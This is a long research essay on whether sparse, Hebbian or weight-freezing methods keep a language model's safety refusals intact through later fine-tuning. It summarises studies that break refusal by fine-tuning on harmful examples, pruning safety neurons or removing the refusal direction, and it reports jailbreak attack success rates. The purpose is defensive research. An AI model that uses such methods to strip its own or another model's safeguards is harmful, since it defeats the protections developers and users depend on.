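Adding a few safety prompts to the background would give too little protection. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 background batches contain harmful requests, and an entry is read in all 10 but in no others. The logarithm in its score falls from 6.9 to 4.5, so the entry keeps about two-thirds of its priority for training. If all 1,000 batches contained harmful requests and the entry was read in every one, its score would be zero. A better design might rank entries separately against general text and safety prompts, and train only those that score highly on both.

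Even this would not separate subjects that share entries. Lin and colleagues found that the entries most important for learning a fact often matched the names in it. The model would probably read many of the same entries for a dosage question and a poison request that name the same drug. Protecting those entries could stop the model from learning the medical fact, while training them could weaken its refusal of the poison request.

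No published experiment appears to have ranked memory entries against safety prompts. The closest work concerns ordinary weights rather than a memory table. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing 1 per cent of a model's parameters to train, including methods designed to find those most critical to safety. *SafeEvo* (2026) restricts safety training to a refusal circuit, a set of neurons that it identifies before training begins.

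Starting with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model would save work, because it is already a chat model and researchers have added memory layers to it. A useful test would fine-tune it on several tasks in a row and measure attack success and over-refusal after each. The test should also include replay with the same safety prompts for comparison. Lin and colleagues argue that replay becomes inefficient as old material accumulates, but in the sequential experiments with Mistral and Llama-3, 500 safety examples per task were enough for a large effect. To justify adding a memory table to the model, ranking would have to preserve refusals better than replay does, or with less over-refusal.

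## Does protecting the weights behind refusal protect refusal?

Sparse methods are meant to protect refusal by leaving certain weights unchanged, on the assumption that a behaviour survives as long as the weights behind it do not change. This is true if an update avoids every weight the model uses to process a harmful request, as an update to a sparse memory table can. But researchers usually protect only the weights that matter most for refusal, and later training can make the model comply with a harmful request without changing any of them.

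### A frozen layer and a reversed answer

Consider a network with two layers. The first layer turns a request into the activity of two hidden units, one for the subject of drugs (h₁) and one for harmful intent (h₂). A question about a safe dose produces the activity (1, 0), and a request for a poison produces (1, 1). The second layer computes

output = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

The network refuses when its output is positive and answers when it is negative. With weights of (−1, 2), the dosage question gives −1, so the network answers it. The poison request gives −1 + 2 = 1, so the network refuses.

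Suppose we then freeze the first layer and train the second to answer the dosage question more firmly, with a target of −3. The harm unit outputs 0 for this question, so v₂ stays at 2 and training changes only v₁, from −1 to −3. The poison request now gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the network answers it.

The first layer still detects harmful intent, and the harm unit still pushes towards refusal as strongly as before. Sparse activity offers the weights behind refusal this same kind of protection. Refusal fails here because the two requests share the subject unit, which now pushes more strongly towards answering.

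Weights of (−3, 4) would give −3 for the dosage question and 1 for the poison request, as required. But this requires doubling v₂, so freezing v₂ to protect refusal would rule out the solution that preserves refusal.

The output on safety-relevant inputs must stay stable. If Δv is the change in the second layer, refusal keeps its full strength when Δv·h = 0 for the activity h of every harmful request. With h = (1, 1), the harmful update (−2, 0) changes the output by −2, while the safe update (−2, 2) leaves it unchanged. Distillation on safety prompts targets this condition directly, because it penalises changes in the output but lets the weights change.

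Language models can also keep recognising harm after they stop refusing. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes tests with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, a probe for recognising harmful requests still scored 0.98 out of 1 in models with three and seven billion parameters, but the score of a probe for the decision to refuse or comply collapsed.

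A Hebbian module that relied on this surviving signal could still fail if its threshold were fixed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on six chat models and reapplied them after fine-tuning the models on 100 harmful examples. The probes still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted relative to the probes' fixed thresholds. In 49 of 72 tests, the probes classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts often helped. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised average accuracy on new prompts from 60 to 71 per cent.

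### Where refusal seems to be

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3 per cent of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. When they removed these weights, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to over 90 per cent, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58 per cent but stayed above 50.

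Other researchers have located refusal in whole layers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes how Shen Li and colleagues found a band of middle layers where a model begins to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. They refined the band's boundaries by scaling the layers and observing the effect on over-refusal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the band covers layers 6 to 12, according to *Surgery* (2026). *SLDR* identifies some layers that increase refusal when strengthened and others that reduce it.

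A third group of studies points to the refusal direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that this single direction controls refusal, but this seems to hold better for some models than for others. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in damaged models by replacing the activity at one layer with the original model's. They then restored only the single direction that best summarised the difference between the two models' activity. This recovered at least 89 per cent of the full replacement's effect in OLMo-2-13B, but between 0 and 39 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

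Several sets of neurons may also be able to produce refusals. *SafeEvo* reports refusal circuits containing less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters. With the other feedforward neurons switched off, the model refused every harmful test request. The test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. Independent searches of the same version of Llama-3-8B found circuits that overlapped by only 26 per cent on average. The circuits also changed gradually during safety training, so a set of neurons chosen once may go out of date.

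Removing neurons or weights shows which ones refusal depends on, but a developer also has to know which other weights could override it. In the two-layer network, v₁ overrides refusal. A search for weights that matter only for refusal would miss v₁, because the harmless answers also depend on it.

### Freezing weights during ordinary fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94 per cent whether they froze nothing or 48 per cent of the weights, and 89 per cent when they froze 67 per cent. Freezing helped more after only 10 examples, when the largest frozen set lowered the rate from 53 to 23 per cent. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

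Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found a larger benefit. After ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, they averaged the attack success rate over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average was 53.8 per cent with no weights frozen, 34.0 per cent with 10 per cent frozen and 18.4 per cent with half frozen.

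Their own method, WSR-Tune, froze only 10 per cent and reached 14.7, because it freezes combinations of weights instead of individual ones. For each weight matrix W, it records the activity that safety examples send into the matrix and finds the main directions of that activity, the columns of a matrix U. It then rewrites the weights as

W̃ = WU

and freezes the entries of W̃ to which refusals are most sensitive. In the two-layer network, the poison request has the activity (1, 1), so the method would fix the sum v₁ + v₂ and train only the difference. Training would then reach (−3, 4), which gives the right answer to both requests.

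The gain from the new coordinates was smaller in a test on school maths with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Plain fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 20.8 per cent and maths accuracy of 41.2 per cent. Freezing important weights individually gave 9.2 and 40.4 per cent, and WSR-Tune gave 6.9 and 39.0 per cent. Freezing individual weights therefore achieved most of the reduction in attack success, although it had achieved almost nothing after 100 Alpaca examples. This is possibly because Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions of every kind, which competes with refusal more directly than maths does.

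Targeting safety neurons can also make fine-tuning less safe. Kim and colleagues tested SN-Tune, which they describe as freezing safety-critical neurons, and it left all six models less safe than plain fine-tuning did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 54.4 per cent with SN-Tune and 9.3 per cent with plain fine-tuning. They ran this rival method themselves, so its settings may not have been the best.

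### When the new data is harmful

Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing against data that directly contradicts refusal. They fine-tuned each of their six models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which destroyed its refusals. They then ran the original and damaged models side by side and replaced the damaged model's activity with the original's, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, refusal returned abruptly at about layer 15 to 17, so the layers up to that depth looked like the ones to protect.

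Repeating the fine-tuning with layers 0 to 17 of the original model frozen reduced refusal of harmful requests from 92–96 per cent to 0–1 per cent. Refusal also fell almost to zero in the other five models with the corresponding layers frozen. In Llama, the depth at which the original activity restored refusal had moved to layer 27 or 28, so the damage was now in layers that fine-tuning could still change.

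The refusal rate somewhat overstates the failure. Across the six models, 30 per cent of replies after training with frozen layers contained no standard refusal but were harmless according to the AI judge Llama Guard, compared with 7 per cent without freezing. Many of these replies restated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the judge classed 89 to 92 per cent of replies as harmful.

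Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT, Shen Li and colleagues' method, which freezes their band of middle layers and trains the rest of the model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, four models refused between 0 and 19 per cent of harmful requests, no clear improvement on freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. Shen Li and colleagues had tested SPPFT on ordinary instructions and on data with a hidden trigger, and found that it largely preserved refusal. The two results are compatible, because harmful examples train a model to give the answers that refusal is meant to prevent.

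Layer freezing worked much better when only a few of the examples were harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after training on 100 examples, as a range over three runs.

| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Same number of layers frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
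| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

With 5 per cent harmful data, the choice of which layers to freeze clearly mattered, and the model still learned the ordinary task almost as well as with nothing frozen. A provider could use this protection when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it would not stop someone who deliberately chose harmful data.

The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. With the layers frozen, refusal was still 91 to 96 per cent after training on five harmful examples alone. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25, which would be 0.5 per cent of a 5,000-example fine-tune. Lee and colleagues didn't test sets that large, and the harmless examples in them might dilute the harmful ones. They also didn't test repeated updates, where a few harmful examples in each could add up.

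### Training refusal into chosen neurons

A developer can also decide where refusal is stored in the first place. Safety Circuit Alignment, the method in *SafeEvo* that confines safety training to a refusal circuit, uses LoRA but multiplies the update by a mask M, which is 1 for neurons in the circuit and 0 for all others:

W′ = W + MBA

The table compares the results, in per cent, with those from ordinary LoRA and from training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. All three methods used written refusals as training data.

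| Neurons trained | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 0.8 | 34.0 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 17.0 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 28.4 |
| Random neurons | 18.9 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

Training random neurons avoided most of the over-refusal, so that benefit comes largely from the sparse update. Training the refusal circuit made both models safer than training random neurons did. Ordinary LoRA made Qwen safer still, but caused much more over-refusal. The models were scored straight after safety training, so these results don't show whether refusal trained into a small circuit would survive later fine-tuning.

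*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model after fine-tuning by adjusting chosen neurons. It finds neurons whose activity signals a harmful prompt, groups those that respond similarly, and trains one shared change for each group. It reuses the groups found in the original model, so a provider doesn't have to search again after every update. In ten models fine-tuned for other purposes, this lowered the average attack success rate from 53.8 to 0.8 per cent. Each repair still requires a new round of safety training, so the method should be compared with retraining on a few dozen refusals.

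### Correcting the update at safety neurons

*Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method that corrects the update after fine-tuning. Like SafeLoRA, the method projects the update onto directions associated with safety, but it does this only at safety neurons, so it edits about 5 per cent of the parameters.

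In a Llama chat model fine-tuned on Alpaca, this correction cut the attack success rate from 55 to 14 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for SafeLoRA. After fine-tuning on school maths, it cut the rate only from 58 to 45 per cent, and maths accuracy fell by one point. Han and colleagues also applied the correction for one safety topic after another, such as child abuse and terrorism, and found that later topics required fewer new changes. They made all these corrections to a single fine-tuned model, so the result doesn't show how the method would cope with a series of new tasks.

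### Making refusal redundant

The opposite strategy is to spread refusal across more of the network, so that it no longer depends on a small set of neurons. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off the safety neurons while training a model to refuse harmful requests, which forced the rest of the network to learn to refuse. For harmless requests, they left all the neurons on and trained the model to match its original answers. They then searched the trained models for safety neurons again and removed those they found. After this, the ten models each gave between 1 and 44 harmful replies to 313 requests, compared with 80 to 279 for the original models.

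*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) removes safety neurons gradually during training, starting with the most important. Removing them all at once would leave little refusal to build on and could damage other abilities. The resulting models were much harder to break by removing neurons or the refusal direction, and they resisted many jailbreaks better.

Neither study shows whether redundancy slows erosion. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude hostile fine-tuning from their study, and Ying and colleagues assume an attacker who removes neurons but doesn't retrain the model.

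Judging by the two-layer network, redundancy could help up to a point. A second harm unit, also with a weight of 2, would let the network refuse the poison request even if one harm unit failed. It raises the output for that request from 1 to 3. Training the dosage answer to −3 then lowers the poison request's output only to 1, so the network still refuses. If training continues until the dosage answer reaches −5, the output for the poison request falls to −1 and refusal fails again.

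The second harm unit can also cause over-refusal. Suppose a nurse's question about lethal doses activates the subject unit fully and each harm unit at 0.3. With one harm unit, the output is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and the network answers. With two, the output is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and the network refuses. Ying and colleagues tested for over-refusal on 100 school maths questions, which are too unlike harmful requests to reveal this problem.

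## Where does the comparison with the brain fail for transformers?

Much of the appeal of sparse Hebbian weights comes from animals, which learn throughout their lives and keep most of their old skills. The fruit fly's smell circuit does this with a fixed first layer, a few active cells for each smell, and dopamine that triggers learning when a shock arrives. An ordinary transformer has none of these during fine-tuning, and switching to a Hebbian rule would not add them.

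### No signal for a wrong answer

A basic Hebbian rule doesn't depend on whether the network's answer was right. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) gives an example from handwritten digits. The pixels at a digit's borders are especially useful for telling it from other digits, but a rule based on correlation can't strengthen the connections from them. The same problem arises with text. A request for a poison and a question about a safe dose may share most of their words, and the few that differ determine whether the model should refuse.

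The lack of an error signal reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares SoftHebb, a leading Hebbian method, with backpropagation in the same network design. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, SoftHebb scored 80.4 per cent and backpropagation 87.0. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the scores were 26.1 and 58.8 per cent.

Hua and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Backpropagation determines whether each weight should rise or fall, and a Hebbian rule determines by how much. This raised the ImageNet score to 53.7 per cent, and in a 50-layer network the combination came within three points of backpropagation (73.1 against 76.0 per cent). On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network scored 86.7 per cent with the combination but only 63.2 per cent with the directions alone, so the Hebbian amounts improved accuracy. However,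 the directions come from a full backward pass through the network, so the combined rule isn't local.

Local methods that go beyond the basic Hebbian product also scale poorly with depth. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPHeRe, which trains each block of an image network to preserve the similarities between its inputs. It uses gradients inside a block but none from later blocks. SPHeRe scored 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, slightly above SoftHebb, but its gains shrank as the researchers added layers. They suspect that noise builds up from layer to layer and that a purely local method lacks the context to remove it.

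They also measured forgetting by teaching networks 100 classes of photographs in stages. SoftHebb scored 51.1 per cent, EWC 72.0, SPHeRe 72.7, and SPHeRe combined with EWC 76.5. SoftHebb's low score may reflect weak learning as well as forgetting, but its Hebbian rule gave it no visible advantage.

In language modelling, the gap between local methods and backpropagation grows with model size. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, trained transformers on web text with backpropagation and with two local methods, which train each layer separately. In one, each layer has its own output and prediction loss. In the other, called Forward-Forward, each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

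| Parameters | Backpropagation | Separate output for each layer | Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-Forward's perplexity was 3.7 times that of backpropagation in the smallest model and 9.2 times in the largest. Both local methods still use gradients within each layer. In *The Hebbian Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Krutsylo replaced those gradients with Hebbian updates, which matched Forward-Forward on two sets of simple images but fell short of backpropagation. Purely Hebbian work on language is at a much earlier stage. *Hebbian learning the local structure of language* (2025) describes a model that learns to divide text without spaces into words, a much simpler task than answering a medical question.

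In another experiment, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of locality on accuracy. They trained a 12-layer image network with a Forward-Forward loss and varied how far error signals could travel. Accuracy was 53.0 per cent when each layer learned alone, 67.6 per cent when signals could cross three layers, and 78.7 per cent when they could cross all twelve. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7 per cent.

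### Local rules that do carry an error

The best reply is that a learning rule can be local and still receive information about errors. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) trains a 10-layer network this way. The network computes its answer, then the training procedure nudges the output towards or away from the correct answer, and the activity in all the other layers adjusts until it settles. Each layer's weights change according to the gap between its settled activity and the activity predicted by the layer below. On full-size ImageNet, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for backpropagation.

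This is strong evidence that locality alone doesn't prevent a network from learning difficult tasks, but weaker evidence that local rules reduce forgetting. As the nudge gets smaller, the updates approach those of gradient descent, and the same weight changes do the same damage to old behaviour whichever method produces them. A local rule that succeeds by imitating the gradient therefore gives little reason to expect that refusals will be better preserved.

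In *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, Loverich (2026) instead uses correct labels to control the Hebbian updates directly, without passing errors backwards through the layers. Every unit in every learned layer belongs to one class. When the network misclassifies an image, or is right by too small a margin, the rule strengthens active connections into the correct class's units and weakens those into the units of the strongest wrong class.

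Loverich tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten units per token, the same design would need 500,000 units in every layer. The rule also weakens connections to wrong answers, the step that made similar digits overwrite each other in the fruit-fly experiments.

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, survey the alternatives to backpropagation and find that each gives up some scale, accuracy, depth or generality. Scattered local updates also run inefficiently on AI chips, which are built for large, dense matrix calculations.

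These results are strong evidence against a language model that learns everything by Hebbian rules, but weaker evidence against adding a Hebbian module to a model already trained by backpropagation. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much an error signal matters in such a module. It examines language models that update their fast weights while reading, using an error-driven rule that compares a target with the weights' own prediction. Removing the prediction, which makes the update resemble a plain Hebbian one, raised the perplexity of a 760-million-parameter model from 12.77 to 13.15. Freezing the fast weights multiplied perplexity by more than four.

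On ordinary text, a nearly Hebbian update kept most of the benefit. But the rest of the model had learned through backpropagation while the error-driven rule was in place. The fast weights also hold a short-term memory, and the experiment didn't test whether such a module can hold a behaviour for months.

### Few features, many weights

When only a few cells are active in the fly's brain, only a few connections change. Transformers can also represent a request with a few features, such as "chemistry" or "harmful intent", but each feature is usually a direction across many units. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, this happens because it lets networks store more features than they have units.

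Two units can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- harmful intent: (1, 0)
- chemistry: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

A question that involves only chemistry activates both units. The code is sparse in features, since only one of the three is active, but a Hebbian update changes the weights from both units and so affects the other features too. If training raises an output by 1 for chemistry, the same output falls by 0.5 for harmful intent, even if no training example contains both features.

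Interference is much smaller in a wide layer. Random directions across 4,096 units typically overlap by about 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, compared with an average of 5 per cent for the sparse patterns in the earlier memory example. Superposition alone therefore doesn't make interference severe. It mainly affects methods that protect chosen weights, because every unit takes part in many features. Freezing the connections of a few units protects small parts of many behaviours without fully protecting any of them.

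Researchers can recover some of the separation with a sparse autoencoder. This small network expands a model's internal activity into a much larger set of units, allows only a few to be active, and learns to reconstruct the original activity from them. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes how this method separated features such as Arabic script and DNA sequences in a one-layer language model. A Hebbian memory could read from the autoencoder's units, where one feature would activate few connections.

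*Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder* (Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev, 2025) used Hebbian rules to train the autoencoder itself on a small language model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them. The autoencoder's units compete to respond, and an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections where the basic rule would strengthen them, pushes the units towards different features. The units became highly selective, but the autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than one trained by backpropagation.

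Poor reconstruction would be a serious problem if the model had to continue its calculation from the reconstructed activity, but it would matter less for a side memory that only had to recognise harmful requests. However, token embeddings contain no context, and whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

Some transformers, called mixture-of-experts models, have partial separation built in. A router sends each token to a few of many parallel feedforward networks, called experts, and the token's gradient leaves the other experts unchanged. The separation is only partial because a request contains many tokens. If the router chose 8 of 256 experts at random for each token, a 20-token request would use nearly half of the experts. All the tokens also share the same attention layers.

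### When the inputs move

The fly's first layer is fixed, so a stored connection keeps its meaning. In a transformer, fine-tuning changes the features that later layers receive as input, as it did with Mistral's refusal direction.

The change is most dangerous when it moves one request's pattern towards another's. Suppose a Hebbian module links a poison request's pattern, (1, 0), to "refuse" and a dosage question's pattern, (0, 1), to "answer". If fine-tuning then changes the poison request's pattern to (0.8, 0.6), "refuse" receives 0.8 and "answer" receives 0.6. Refusal's lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, even though the module's weights have not changed. The pattern has rotated by only 37 degrees, and beyond 45 degrees the module would favour answering.

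Local learning in every layer can make this worse. Wu and colleagues point out that when all the layers learn at once from separate objectives, each layer must keep adapting to changes in the inputs it receives from the layer before. In their small test networks, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then levelled off at a value that depended on the number of layers. Backpropagation also changes each layer's inputs, but all its updates serve the same objective.

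A provider can prevent drift by freezing everything before the memory, as sparse memory finetuning does. The model can then learn only what its existing features can express. This may reduce accuracy only slightly if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Deng and colleagues trained the main layers of a network on one set of photographs, froze them, and trained only the final classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 80.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 when the main layers had also learned from CIFAR-10. But learning a new programming language or an unfamiliar branch of medicine might need features that the frozen layers lack.

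### Keeping memories apart while carrying refusal over

Separate codes protect a memory by preventing other inputs from reaching it. Refusal needs that protection, but it also has to extend to inputs that look different from the training examples. A model that learned to refuse a request in English should also refuse it in Portuguese, in verse or as part of a computer program.

If a model has learned to refuse an English request for a poison, the same request in Portuguese should activate the stored refusal, but an English question about a safe dose of the same substance should not.

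If the model's features mostly reflect wording, the Portuguese request might have a similarity of 0.7 to the original and the dosage question 0.8. If they mostly reflect meaning, the figures might be 0.9 and 0.5. The table uses the fly model's overlap formula to calculate the percentage of active units each input would share with the original request.

| Units active | Wording: Portuguese request | Wording: dosage question | Meaning: Portuguese request | Meaning: dosage question |
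|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 | 87 | 93 | 71 |
| 5% | 41 | 55 | 74 | 22 |
| 1% | 25 | 40 | 63 | 10 |

A sparser code always reduces the interference from the dosage question, but it also weakens the refusal in Portuguese. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the features reflect meaning or wording. If they reflect meaning, cutting activity from 50 to 1 per cent nearly removes the interference and keeps about two-thirds of the overlap that carries the refusal over to Portuguese. If they reflect wording, the translated request loses a larger share of its overlap than the dosage question does, so the model becomes worse at distinguishing which of the two to refuse.

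Sparse activity therefore exaggerates the similarities that the features already contain, but a model still has to learn which similarities matter, which brings back the problem of credit assignment. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents a brain-inspired language model with sparse activity and reports an early test of training it without backpropagation through time, the procedure that passes errors back to earlier points in a text. The model kept some ability to predict language but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating, an ability that refusal needs. The design was not optimised for this kind of training, so a better version might do more.

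Sparse autoencoders involve a similar choice about how finely to divide features. In Bricken's work, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, one of which responded only to base64 that decodes into readable text. If a "harmful request" feature divided in the same way, a refusal attached to one of the resulting features might miss requests that activate the others.

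### What else protects memory in a brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles this trade-off with two memory systems. The hippocampus learns individual experiences quickly and stores them in sparse, well-separated patterns. The neocortex learns slowly, in overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays its memories to the neocortex, particularly during sleep, so that new experiences mix with older knowledge instead of overwriting it.

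On this theory, sparse Hebbian weights resemble the hippocampus but not the neocortex. The hippocampus is suited to remembering a particular conversation or fact. Refusal is closer to what the neocortex learns, because it has to apply to requests the model has never seen. Slow learning and replay protect what the neocortex has learned, and a provider can already use both by lowering the learning rate and mixing safety examples into the new data. The sleep-like phase that partly restored forgotten images was an attempt to add replay to a Hebbian method.

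A sparse module could still act as the hippocampus by holding new facts while the main model stays frozen. But moving those facts into the main weights takes ordinary training, which can erode refusal unless the replay includes safety examples.

Brains also control when their synapses change. Hua and colleagues describe evidence that dopamine can permit or block Hebbian learning, and can turn the weakening of a synapse into strengthening. Researchers summarise these effects with a three-factor rule, which multiplies the Hebbian product by a signal m, as AutoHebb does. Al Mubasher and Awad explain that a synapse can also keep a temporary trace of recent activity, so a later signal still affects the right connections.

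A single signal for the whole network gives only coarse guidance. If a model complied with a harmful request and m were set to −1, the rule would weaken all the active connections, including those used to recognise the substance or form grammatical sentences. Al Mubasher and Awad discuss e-prop, which sends each unit a different signal and combines it with local traces. It came closer to backpropagation's performance on speech and video games, but no network trained with it has matched a standard transformer at language.

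Something must also supply the signal at the right time. The shock does this for the fly, and feedback on each answer did it for AutoHebb. Medical training data would give no such feedback on refusal, so the provider would have to test the model on safety examples during training, and could use those same examples for replay.

People still forget despite all these mechanisms, though more gradually than the early neural networks did. Good memory doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that neuroscience could help make AI safer, but it also points to war, prejudice and people's openness to manipulation. It recommends copying only particular useful properties of the brain, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

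### When gradient descent looks Hebbian

*Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a sharp line between brains and transformers. It shows that gradient descent can come to resemble Hebbian learning near the end of training. The two kinds of update always share an input factor, but here the whole updates also start to point in similar directions.

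The cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and is a standard part of training. If g is the change that the learning rule proposes and γ is the strength of the decay, the weights change by

ΔW = g − γW

When training has settled, the average weight change is zero, so the average g must equal γW. This means that, on average, the learning rule pushes the weights away from zero just enough to cancel the decay. A plain Hebbian rule also pushes weights away from zero, so the two updates point in the same direction on average.

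For example, suppose a network has one weight, an input of 1, a target of 1 and γ = 0.1. Training settles at w = 0.909, where the output is also 0.909. The gradient part of the update is 1 − 0.909 = 0.091, which the decay exactly cancels. The Hebbian product of input and output is 0.909. Both are positive, so at this point the gradient part and the Hebbian rule push the weight in the same direction.

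Koplow and colleagues measured the agreement by the cosine similarity of the two updates. In a transformer with two layers and a vocabulary of 16 tokens, trained with Adam, the similarity rose from −0.02 without weight decay to 0.50 with a little and 0.99 with more. In larger networks, some layers moved in the anti-Hebbian direction, and adding noise to the weights could also reverse the effect.

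The result suggests that a brain whose synapses appear to follow a Hebbian rule might be learning from errors in some more complicated way. If so, the brain's resistance to forgetting is poor evidence for Hebbian learning, because the Hebbian pattern could be a side effect of that learning from errors.

The resemblance does not protect refusal, as the network with one weight shows. If fine-tuning changes the target from 1 to −1, the gradient part of the update becomes −1 − 0.909 = −1.909, while the Hebbian product of the input and the network's own output is still 0.909. The agreement existed only because the network had settled on its old task, so it disappears with the first step of the new one, and the old answer is lost as quickly as before.

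The resemblance is also weak evidence of what a network has learned. Koplow and colleagues replaced the gradient with signals from a random, untrained network, so the network being trained could learn nothing useful. With enough weight decay, its updates still came to look Hebbian, reaching a similarity of 0.50 in a small network without attention. Networks trained with actual Hebbian rules performed poorly, and the networks that generalised best tended to show little Hebbian or anti-Hebbian alignment.

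The resemblance also doesn't make the activity sparse, and sparse activity provided most of the protection in the fruit-fly model. Two requests whose activity overlaps before training settles can overlap just as much afterwards.

Weight decay can itself contribute to forgetting. During the original training, updates from the old data offset the decay of the weights behind refusal. When fine-tuning leaves that data out, there may be nothing to offset it. The effect is slow at common settings. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by about 2 per cent in 1,000 steps. LoRA avoids this for the original weights because they stay frozen, but a provider that retrains all the weights every few hours would repeat the loss with each update.
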